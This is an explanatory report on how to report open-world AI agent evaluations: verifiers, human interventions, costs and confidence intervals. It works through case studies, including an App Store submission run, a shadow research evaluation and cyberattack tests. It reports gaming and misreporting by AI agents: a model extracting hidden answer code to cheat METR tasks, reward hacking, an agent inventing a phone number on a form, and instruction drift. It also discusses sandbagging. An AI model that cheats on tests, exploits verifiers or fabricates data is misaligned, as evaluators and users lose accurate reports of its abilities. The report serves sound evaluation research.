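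Two judges can agree closely and still be inaccurate, because they may share a blind spot or both reject everything. A report should therefore also give the judge's accuracy against human labels, separately for good and bad work, and the share of its verdicts that people checked. It should state the judge's exact version, settings, prompt and rubric (the written criteria for grading). It should also say whether the judge received the whole log or only the finished product, and whether its input identified the model that did the work.

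### Domain experts

Experts can judge qualities that nobody can write a test for, such as whether a research paper is worth publishing. But they are expensive, they disagree, and they may have opinions about AI or about how the job should be done. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main research questions of two papers that were not yet public, then asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing it.

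The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One, which the team calls Personas, is about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other, TabPFN, is about how to detect when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data have changed. Since neither paper was public, the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online.

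In the main runs, the agents used Claude Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning in the OpenClaw scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 in API credits to pay for model use, further credits to rent processors for experiments, a virtual machine and web access. The team intervened to work around a scaffold bug, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for more readable papers.

The agents did all the engineering without help, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving Personas 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and TabPFN 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject"). Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN attempt, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no signal could work. From the logs, the team identified five failure modes:

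- Poor judgment about what makes research publishable. The agents drew conclusions from small, hand-picked or synthetic data.
- Uncreative responses to problems. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the study.
- Ineffective backtracking. The TabPFN agent gave up on all six of its approaches within fourteen hours and never started afresh, although days remained.
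- Poor awareness of resources. Both agents finished with more than half of their API budget unspent.
- Instruction drift. The agents gradually stopped following explicit rules, for example on the length of the paper.

The team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether the first scaffold had caused the failures, and saw most of them again. This agent also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It did better in one respect, finding and using a real dataset in which the data had changed. The team had spent less time adapting this scaffold than the first one. It could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

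The judges had several possible biases. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and after months of work on the same questions they might have preferred their own approach. All four reviewers are co-authors of the evaluation. One of them, Stephan Rabanser, also co-wrote the original TabPFN paper and was on the core team that ran the experiments. Some of the core team are known for arguing that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely soon, a view that the rejections seem to support. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all of this. In a shorter account, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they add that they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team of future evaluations.

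Bias alone is unlikely to explain verdicts this clear. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted also raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the AI reviewers' rejections are weaker support than they seem, because both papers were bad and nobody knows whether these reviewers would have accepted a good one.

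The design also lacks a control like METR's 47 human patches. The experts did not grade a human answer to the same question without knowing who wrote it, so there is no estimate of how often they would reject good work. That omission will matter much more if a future agent's paper falls near the borderline. Outsiders can regrade the Personas attempt, but the team has withheld the agent's TabPFN paper and detailed logs until the original paper is public.

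When experts judge success, a report should state who they are, how the evaluators chose them, whether they were paid, and what rubric they used. It should also state whether the experts knew that an AI had done the work and whether they scored it independently before discussing it. The report should disclose any ties that may give an expert an interest in the developer's success or, as in a shadow evaluation, in the agent's failure.

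### Outside institutions

An app store, a conference or a paying customer is a valuable verifier because the evaluators do not control its verdict. But these verifiers apply their own standards for their own purposes, which may have little to do with what the evaluation is meant to measure. Apple's approval of an app whose submission form contained an invented phone number shows only that the submission got past Apple's checks.

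Institutions can judge the same work inconsistently. Kirgis and colleagues chose not to use blind peer review partly because of two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. An agent can also write papers cheaply, so a developer could submit dozens and announce only the one that got in. The company Sakana submitted three AI-written manuscripts to a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. A report that gives the number of submissions and the venue is much more informative than one that says only that an AI paper passed peer review.

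A sale is evidence that somebody wanted the product at that price, but it is weaker evidence of quality if the buyer is a friend of the evaluators or was curious to buy something from an AI. Reports that rely on an outside institution to judge success should state how many submissions or offers the agent made, including the unsuccessful ones, and what the institution is known to check. They should also disclose whether the institution knew about the AI and whether it has any connection with the evaluators or the developer.

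*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks verifiers for AI-produced research by strength. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, with human judgment and a model's opinion near the bottom. The ranking is useful, but a strong verifier may test something narrower than what a reader cares about, as METR's comparison of tests and maintainers shows. Where possible, evaluators should use more than one kind of verifier and report each verdict separately. They should also release what others need to check their results. Of the 24 research systems Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had published code, but only 38% had published the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

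### When the agent exploits the verifier

The error formula assumes the verifier makes mistakes at fixed rates. Reward hacking breaks that assumption, because an agent that games the scoring rule will find the particular bad work that the verifier accepts. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the scoring code checks only the places along the way, an agent can get credit for a driving route. An error rate measured on honest attempts would not show how often this happens.

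In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

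| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does the tasks under the rules. If METR leaves those attempts out, it avoids assuming that the model would have failed without cheating, but it loses all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. An evaluator who trusted the scoring code would get the figure of over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

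METR also discloses its ties to the developer, OpenAI. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on non-public information.

The same problem had affected an earlier model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from reward hacking. OpenAI recommends that reports show which successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. Evaluators should also write down what counts as cheating before the run, because afterwards they know which rule gives the result they want.

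### Full marks or partial credit

A scoring rule can change the ranking of systems even when nobody cheats. *OSWorld 2.0* has an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. The developers report both the share of tasks in which an agent passed every checkpoint and the average partial credit. These are the scores for the three models they tested with several actions allowed per step:

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average partial credit |
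|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 is five points ahead of GPT-5.5 in completed tasks but slightly behind it in partial credit. The completion rate is more useful to someone who wants to hand over a whole job, because an expense claim with one wrong amount may be worthless. Partial credit is more useful to someone who plans to finish the work personally or wants to track progress on tasks that agents can't yet complete. An open-world evaluation with a single task can provide both measures by listing milestones and stating before the run which ones the agent must reach to succeed.

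A percentage also depends on which tasks the evaluators count. *LongHorizon-Harness* uses all 108 tasks in the June 2026 release of the benchmark. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses the August release and only the 82 tasks that run offline. One of those tasks had no valid score because its setup failed, and the paper counts it as zero. Because the paper discloses this, a reader who disagrees can recalculate the average over the other 81.

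## Which limits, costs and human help should be reported?

The same model can get different results under different constraints. These include limits on time, money and human help, what the agent knows about the test, its permissions, its internet access and the rule for ending the run. In the shadow evaluation of AI research, for example, the team extended the five-day deadline by a day. Without that detail, a reader would think the agents finished a day sooner than they did.

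### How each limit changes the result

Permissions determine which obstacles an agent can get past by itself. In the App Store experiment, the agent had administrator rights on a virtual Mac and could see and control the screen. When a command hung because macOS was waiting for someone to click "Allow", the agent took a screenshot and simulated the click. With narrower permissions, it would have had to ask a person. But few companies would give an agent so much control. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the security risks of their scaffold, OpenClaw, may keep people from adopting such systems even as the models improve.

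An agent with internet access may find a finished solution to the task, so evaluators should state which sites it could reach and whether the logs show that it found a solution. If they block the internet, the agent may fail because it can't look up something that any competent person would.

Agents usually do better with more time and money because they can make more attempts. On many real-world tasks, they keep improving as the budget grows, so a failure with $100 is weak evidence about how an agent would do with $10,000. Evaluators should report both the budget limit and the amount spent, since an agent can waste its budget or leave much of it unused, as in the shadow evaluation.

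A person can help an AI system past an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, or can give it the idea that solves the task. The rules should therefore distinguish practical help, such as approving a login, from advice about the task itself.

A stopping rule sets when the run ends, for example on success, at a deadline, when the money runs out, or after a day without progress. Evaluators who decide this during the run can unintentionally bias the result by giving extra hours to an agent that seems close to succeeding and stopping one that seems unlikely to succeed.

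### The first CRUX experiment

The App Store task was the first experiment in Kapoor and colleagues' CRUX project. The team gave Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, a GitHub account, a Gmail account and an Apple developer account. The agent had to do every step except those that Apple reserves for people, such as setting up the developer account and releasing the app to the public. The agent succeeded if the app was published, and the team also counted how often people had to intervene. The agent could ask for help at any time, and the team checked on it once a day in case it had stalled without reporting a problem.

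Setting up the virtual Mac, the logging and the accounts took about eight person-hours and $50 in API costs. The team then did two dry runs, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers with test apps. The dry runs exposed bugs in the scaffold, which the team fixed before the main run.

Dry runs keep a broken setup from spoiling an expensive test, but they also let evaluators tune the system to the task. If evaluators rewrite the prompt after watching the agent fail, the main run is no longer a first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues disclose how many dry runs they held and where they stopped, but don't list the bugs or the fixes. A short list would show whether the changes only repaired the setup or also gave the agent information about the task.

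In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build the breathing-exercise app, complete the paperwork and submit everything to Apple. Apple approved it ten days later. The app works, but its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has formatting errors. The phone number the agent invented for Apple's form is reserved for fictional use.

Four weeks before publishing the results, the researchers notified Apple's product security team. They were worried that spammers could soon use agents to submit thousands of apps.

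### What the $1,000 paid for

The run cost about $1,000 in API fees, but only about $25 went to building and submitting the app. The rest paid for checking whether Apple had reached a decision. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge in the essay version that waking the agent every five minutes raised the cost significantly.

Partway through the wait, the agent cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3 without being prompted. It began delegating the checks to subagents, which did not need its entire context, and keeping shorter daily memory files. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

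The total therefore depends more on Apple's queue and the polling interval than on the difficulty of the task. It also leaves out human labour. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the eight hours of setup would add $800 and nearly double the cost of the experiment. A spammer would pay for the setup only once, so over a thousand apps, the $800 and the $50 in API costs would come to less than a dollar per app.

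Evaluators should break the cost down by phase and list the hours people spent on setup, monitoring, help and judging the result. They should give token counts as well as dollars, because providers change their prices. The total should include dry runs and abandoned attempts. If there are enough attempts, evaluators can also report success per dollar.

### One intervention, two or five

Kapoor and colleagues state in their abstract that the agent needed "only a single avoidable manual intervention". People intervened five times in all, and Kapoor and colleagues attribute the other four interventions to Apple's rules or to infrastructure.

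Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, such as those for two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, so a person had to handle them. The team also had to approve the app's release, and someone had to restart OpenClaw's background program after it crashed. These are three kinds of event, but there were four interventions, which the authors never list individually. In the essay, they mention that the agent had to ask the team to log in to the developer account, which may be the fourth.

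The authors blame only the fifth intervention on the agent. The agent asked for help because it could not find the developer account credentials, which the team had provided earlier. A team member suggested reusing them and completing the two-factor login. The agent searched its memory but did not try to sign in. It found that a digital key for App Store Connect, Apple's site for managing apps, was still stored where it expected, and used the key to resume checking the app's status. The authors describe this as a failure of memory management, not a gap in capability. Counting it against the agent still seems right, because the task required keeping track of things for ten days.

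The crash is harder to classify, and the authors themselves flag their decision as a judgment call. If the claim is about Claude Opus 4.6, restarting the scaffold is incidental help, like replacing a worker's broken keyboard. If the claim is about the whole configuration, then OpenClaw is part of the system tested and its crash is a failure of that system. The headline would then be two interventions instead of one:

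| What the evaluators count | Number |
|---|---|
| Every intervention | 5 |
| Interventions caused by the model or its scaffold | 2 |
| Interventions that the authors attribute to the agent | 1 |

The interventions required by Apple's rules also matter for the warning about spam. Kapoor and colleagues rightly leave them out when they assess what the agent can do. But a spammer with a thousand apps would need people to approve logins and releases. They argue that the setup work only has to be done once, but they don't estimate how often these other steps would recur.

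The essay's headline instead reports "just two errors, one of which required manual intervention". The second error is the made-up phone number. Both headlines are accurate, but only the essay's includes the mistake that nobody had to fix. If the agent had asked the team for a real number, as it should have, people would have intervened six times. Counting interventions can therefore make an agent that makes things up look more autonomous than one that asks.

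### Keeping an intervention record

If evaluators publish an itemised record of interventions, readers who disagree with a classification can change it and count again. For each intervention, the record should give the time, the trigger, who acted, what they supplied and whether it was avoidable. Two rows for the App Store experiment might look like this:

| Time | Trigger | Who acted | What they supplied | Avoidable? |
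|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the wait for Apple's decision | The agent could not find the credentials for the developer account and asked for help | A member of the research team | A suggestion to reuse the earlier credentials and complete the two-factor login | Yes. The authors attribute it to the agent's memory |
| During the run | OpenClaw's background program crashed | The research team | A manual restart | Not by the agent, according to the authors. Yes, if the scaffold is part of the system tested |

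A finished record would have exact dates and times from the logs. It should also include advice that the agent did not ask for and requests that the evaluators refused. The column on what people supplied matters most, because "one intervention" could mean a click or an hour of expert advice. In the credentials case, the agent solved the problem in a different way from the one the team member suggested, but only after a person had responded. Readers can decide how much credit to give the agent.

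Evaluators should define "avoidable" before the run, for the same reason that they should define cheating beforehand.

### Telling the agent about the test

The CRUX team told the agent that this was an evaluation. The team said it would judge the agent on how often it needed avoidable human input, but that the agent could freely hand over some obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs. The team feared that without this explanation, the agent might avoid asking for help even when it should, and so do worse than it could.

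Kapoor and colleagues had two further reasons. The first is that hiding a test is becoming impractical, because models increasingly recognise evaluations, and future agents may come across published descriptions of CRUX while working on something else. They also argue that evaluation awareness mainly threatens tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as people want. A model that behaves well only when it believes someone is watching can pass such a test and then behave differently in use. But an agent that gets an app published in a capability test has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested.

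This argument holds only when a model succeeds. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, so its failure may not show that it lacks the ability. The argument also covers only the question that the evaluators set out to answer. Their most worrying finding, the invented phone number, concerns the agent's honesty, and what they told the agent may have greatly affected that.

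They suggest two ways the evaluation might have led the agent to invent a number. In the paper, they write that their framing of the scoring rule may have encouraged the agent to avoid visibly asking for help, even if it had to invent data. In the essay, they say that the agent may have used a fictional number because it knew about the evaluation. One run can't show which explanation is right, or whether either is, since the agent might have given the same fake number to a user who hadn't mentioned a test.

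Evaluators who tell an agent that it is being tested should report the exact wording and what they said about scoring. If they conceal the test, they should report any sign in the logs that the agent suspected it was being tested. Telling the agent usually doesn't undermine a capability test, but evaluators should be cautious about using the results to infer how honestly the agent behaves elsewhere.

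### California's count of human takeovers

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to file annual reports on "disengagements" with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. A disengagement occurs when the car leaves autonomous mode because the technology has failed or because safe operation requires the test driver to take over immediately. Companies report how far the cars drove in autonomous mode, along with the cause and location of each disengagement. In later years, they also report whether the car or a person initiated it.

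A disengagement report resembles an intervention record, but each company decides which takeovers were needed for safety. In its first report, published in January 2016, Google listed 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles. It said that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons that it did not have to report. A company with a narrower definition of "routine" would have reported more disengagements for the same driving.

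Companies also test on different roads, which makes their disengagement rates hard to compare. For 2019, Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one per 18,000 miles, and Waymo reported 110 in about 1.45 million, or about one per 13,000. Baidu's rate was lower, but difficult situations are much more frequent on a busy city street than on a quiet suburban road, and six events are too few for a stable rate. A company that wants a low disengagement rate also has reason to choose easy roads and to let the car drive a little longer before the driver takes over. The CRUX agent had a similar incentive not to ask for help.

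In April 2025, the department proposed replacing the disengagement reports with more specific reports on failures of the driving system. Anyone comparing figures from different years should check which rules applied to each. Evaluators running open-world tests should record every takeover, including the routine ones, and classify them afterwards. They should also report enough about the task and its difficulty for readers to interpret the count.

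### Human work before the run

An intervention record starts when the run starts, so it misses any earlier human work that contributed to the result. In September 2026, such work became the subject of a public dispute about an AI system's role in a biological discovery.

Anthropic claimed in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial system behind widely used gene-editing tools. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by the company's researchers Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how agents searched gene databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In viruses that infect bacteria, the agents found a group of these enzymes whose genes lie beside a long array of repeated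 DNA and a partner gene. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents worked on the search for 21 hours. Nobody has yet established what the system does.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had regularly used Claude for the past three years to write code, draft manuscripts and do other tasks, according to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes with Claude. His group had also told Claude about an unpublished analysis of data from a 2022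 experiment, and Anthropic's agents later used the same data.

Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models, though he says he can't be sure. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, that its molecular biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. The newspaper reviewed messages and other records that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in Mestre's research. The records support his account of what he shared, but they don't show that any of it reached the model that ran the search. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* also says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

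Much of the argument confuses the claim that Claude found the system first with the claim that it found the system without human guidance. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company noted that earlier studies had already identified the underlying enzyme, but it credits Claude with apparently being the first to recognise the array and the additional protein. Mestre says his group had found both more than a year earlier. If he is right, Claude was not first, but it could still have found them independently.

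Whether Claude worked without guidance depends on the examples and instructions it received. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases and, as Scripps News reports, asked for "interesting new examples". The Irish Times reports that the scientists did not describe their exact prompts. The wording matters because asking the agents to look for repeated DNA would reveal much of the answer, while asking for anything unusual would leave them to notice the repeats themselves.

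Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude worked independently. They report that the session transcripts show it examining the DNA sequences directly and recognising the unusual repeats, and they link this behaviour to internal signals in the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This is better evidence than the word "autonomously" alone, and complete logs would let outsiders check it. But logs can't show what a model learned in training. For that, readers depend on the developer's account of its training data, and here the developer is also the company making the claim.

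Evaluators should describe the human work that preceded a run as carefully as the help people gave during it. This includes any earlier findings they know of on the same question, published or not, and any examples, tests or software the agent received. They should also state who chose the final result from the candidates. In the enzyme search, the agents' 3,500 candidates were narrowed to a shortlist of 20, and readers need to know whether a person or an agent made that shortlist to judge how much Claude discovered.

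## How can uncertainty be stated after only a few runs?

Even a complete account of the system, the verifier, the limits and the human help describes only one run, and a second run of the same configuration may end quite differently. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another.

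Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes its choice of words less random, doesn't remove this variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a configuration's best and worst overall scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and it persisted at temperature zero. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. An open-world evaluation usually has one task to average over instead of 500, so chance affects its result far more.

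### Four questions about one result

A reader may want to know four different things, and one run helps with only some of them:

| Question | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system do this task at all? | Yes, under the reported conditions | Unknown |
| How often does it succeed at this task? | Probably more than 2.5% of the time | Probably less than 97.5% of the time |
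| How often would it succeed at similar tasks? | Unknown without other tasks | Unknown without other tasks |
| Will the result hold next year? | Unknown without a later test | Unknown without a later test |

Repeating the same task answers only the second question more precisely. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. When they tested the finished programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement remained, a drop that no number of extra runs on the original data would have shown.

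### Exact binomial intervals

Let p be the chance that a run succeeds. A 95% confidence interval for p is a range that evaluators calculate from their results, using a method that gives a range containing p in at least 95% of repeated evaluations. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of lying in this particular range, although *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that people often read it that way.

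The exact binomial interval leaves out a value of p if it would give a result at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, or a result at least as low less than 2.5% of the time. For one success in one run, the lower limit is simply p = 0.025, and nothing rules out 100%. For no success in three runs, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit comes from the chance of three failures in a row:

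> (1 − p)³ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/3) ≈ 0.71

An agent that failed three times may therefore still succeed in up to 71% of its runs. Other small samples give these intervals:

| Successes | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5–100% |
| 0 of 3 | 0–71% |
| 3 of 3 | 29–100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| 10 of 10 | 69–100% |

Most introductory textbooks calculate an interval as the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This formula is useless after only a few runs. After one success in one run, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which works for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that Bayesian intervals and Wilson intervals remain accurate on small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested several methods on sets of 15 pass-or-fail results. Intervals from the bootstrap,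 a popular method that resamples the data, were supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time. They contained it only 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals.

Wilson intervals are usually a little narrower than exact ones. For zero successes in ten runs, the Wilson interval is 0–28% and the exact interval is 0–31%. Either is acceptable, but evaluators should say which they used.

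### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version did so in 6 of 10.

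The exact intervals are about 7–65% for the early version and 26–88% for the newer one. Both versions can clearly complete this attack, but the results are weak evidence that the newer one does so more often. If the two were equally good, chance would split their nine successes in twenty runs at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

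Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear, so the overlap isn't itself the test. The result also doesn't show that the versions are equally good. The newer one completed AISI's second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which the early version had failed to do. That makes an improvement more likely, but AISI didn't say in its first post how many attempts the early version had. If it had ten, the difference between no successes and three would also be fairly weak.

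AISI also reports how many steps the models completed, which uses more of the data than a count of full successes. The early version averaged 22 of 32 steps. The charts shade the range between the best and worst runs, but this isn't a confidence interval. As evaluators add runs, the range can only stay the same or grow, while a confidence interval tends to shrink. A list of the steps completed in each run would let readers calculate either.

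Comparisons based on three runs of each agent are even less reliable. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka drew three runs from each of two agents on the same model, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. They estimate that distinguishing agents as close in performance as the ones they tested would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

### When runs are not independent

The binomial calculation requires every run to have the same chance of success and no run to affect another. Ten runs with the same prompt, scaffold and simulated network may meet these conditions for estimating how often that exact setup succeeds, but not for estimating how often the model succeeds at network attacks in general. A lucky prompt or an unusually easy network would help all ten runs at once.

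Statisticians can convert such runs into an equivalent number of independent ones:

> effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between runs that share a setup is 0.2, ten runs give about as much information as 3.6 independent ones. If the correlation is 1, they give only as much as a single run. Evaluators rarely know the correlation, so they should at least list what the runs had in common. If they can do ten runs and want to make a general claim, they will usually learn more by varying the prompt and the target than by repeating one setup ten times.

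Runs can also affect each other directly. An agent may keep memory files from its last attempt, or an app reviewer may recognise a second app that looks like the first. Conditions can change between runs as well, because companies that host models may update them without notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the model names and agent versions but could not prevent such updates. For one set of runs, they compared the average of the first half with that of the second and found no drift. Other evaluators could do the same, since the check needs no extra runs.

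### Counting every attempt

An agent that rarely succeeds will probably succeed at least once if it gets enough attempts. Researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. For independent attempts at one task:

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 5% chance of success per run has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 runs (pass@20 = 1 − 0.95²⁰). A reported success therefore means little without the number of runs. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 2.5–100% after one success in one run, but 0.1–25% after one success in 20. This calculation assumes that the evaluators fixed the number of runs in advance. If they instead ran the agent until it first succeeded, on the twentieth run, the appropriate interval is narrower, about 0.1–18%.

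The number of runs should include abandoned ones. If evaluators give up on two runs and the third succeeds, the result is one success in three, with an interval of about 1–91%. They may leave out a run that stopped for a reason unrelated to the agent, such as a power cut, but only under a rule they wrote beforehand. Dry runs should be reported separately. If they stop before the end, as in the App Store experiment, they can't succeed, so they don't belong in the success rate.

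One run may also contain many attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers within a run and, in one condition, told them after each submission whether it was correct. This is a legitimate way to measure an upper bound, but a success on the fortieth submission doesn't show that the model would have succeeded on its first attempt.

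The opposite measure, written pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. For one task it is p^k, so an agent that succeeds 60% of the time has a 22% chance of three successes in a row. Neither formula works if p is an average over many tasks. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, the agent DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 88% of them at least once in five attempts. It actually solved 52.9%, because it kept failing on the same hard tasks. For the same reason, a high pass@k on one task doesn't mean more attempts would solve a different one.

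Choosing the best of several attempts makes sense for someone who only wants a good product, but the best score may come from a run that broke the rules. In the main flight-delay study, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Evaluators should disqualify such runs before choosing one to present, and report how many runs they chose from.

### Success per dollar

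Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate per dollar, or pass@k for a large k, alongside a best-case result where possible. The average cost of one success is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. Suppose that one agent succeeds 5% of the time at $10 per run and another succeeds 60% of the time at $300 per run. A success costs an average of $200 with the first agent and $500 with the second. The first agent is cheaper if failures do no harm and the user can easily recognise a success. If someone has to spend an hour checking each attempt, the first agent may be far more expensive.

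The number of tokens needed per success is as uncertain as the success rate, p. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, so 3 successes in 10 runs means at most about 330 million tokens per success. Across the interval for p, that upper limit ranges from about 150 million to 1.5 billion.

The success rate also depends on the budget. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit, so "3 of 10" describes its performance with that budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger budgets raised scores substantially on several benchmarks, and that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. They want evaluators to show performance across a range of budgets instead of at one fixed limit. For a single long run, a timeline of milestones and cumulative cost is a reasonable substitute.

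### Measuring reliability

Two agents with the same success rate can be very different to work with. One always fails on the same kind of task, while the other fails unpredictably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures to capture such differences. The researchers are from the Princeton group behind CRUX. They borrow four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

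| Dimension | What the measures capture |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures |
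| Safety | How often the agent breaks constraints, and how serious the violations are |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, and there were hardly any on GAIA. Models became better at estimating their own chances of success, but they still often solved a task in one run and failed it in the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

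Outcome consistency on a single task is measured as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. It is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The early version of Mythos Preview scores 0.16 on The Last Ones and the newer version only 0.04, although the newer one succeeded twice as often. A consistency score is therefore misleading without the success rate beside it. Using only five runs per task also makes agents look more consistent than they are. A task that an agent solves half the time would score 0.20 on average instead of 0. The team found low consistency despite this bias, and the true values would be even lower.

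The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Rabanser and colleagues also respond to the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfect model would be, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

Few open-world evaluators can afford to run a whole task five times, but they can often repeat the cheap parts. In the App Store experiment, ten more attempts that stopped before submission would have cost about $25 each and shown how consistently the agent reached that point. Evaluators can also ask the agent how confident it is before they learn the outcome.

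### What no interval includes

A confidence interval covers random variation between runs under the same conditions. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A thousand more runs would give a very precise success rate against undefended networks, but AISI would still not know whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

An interval also doesn't account for changes in the internet, answers the agent finds there, or the chance that the chosen task suits the agent. Judgment calls in scoring can matter more than any of these, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

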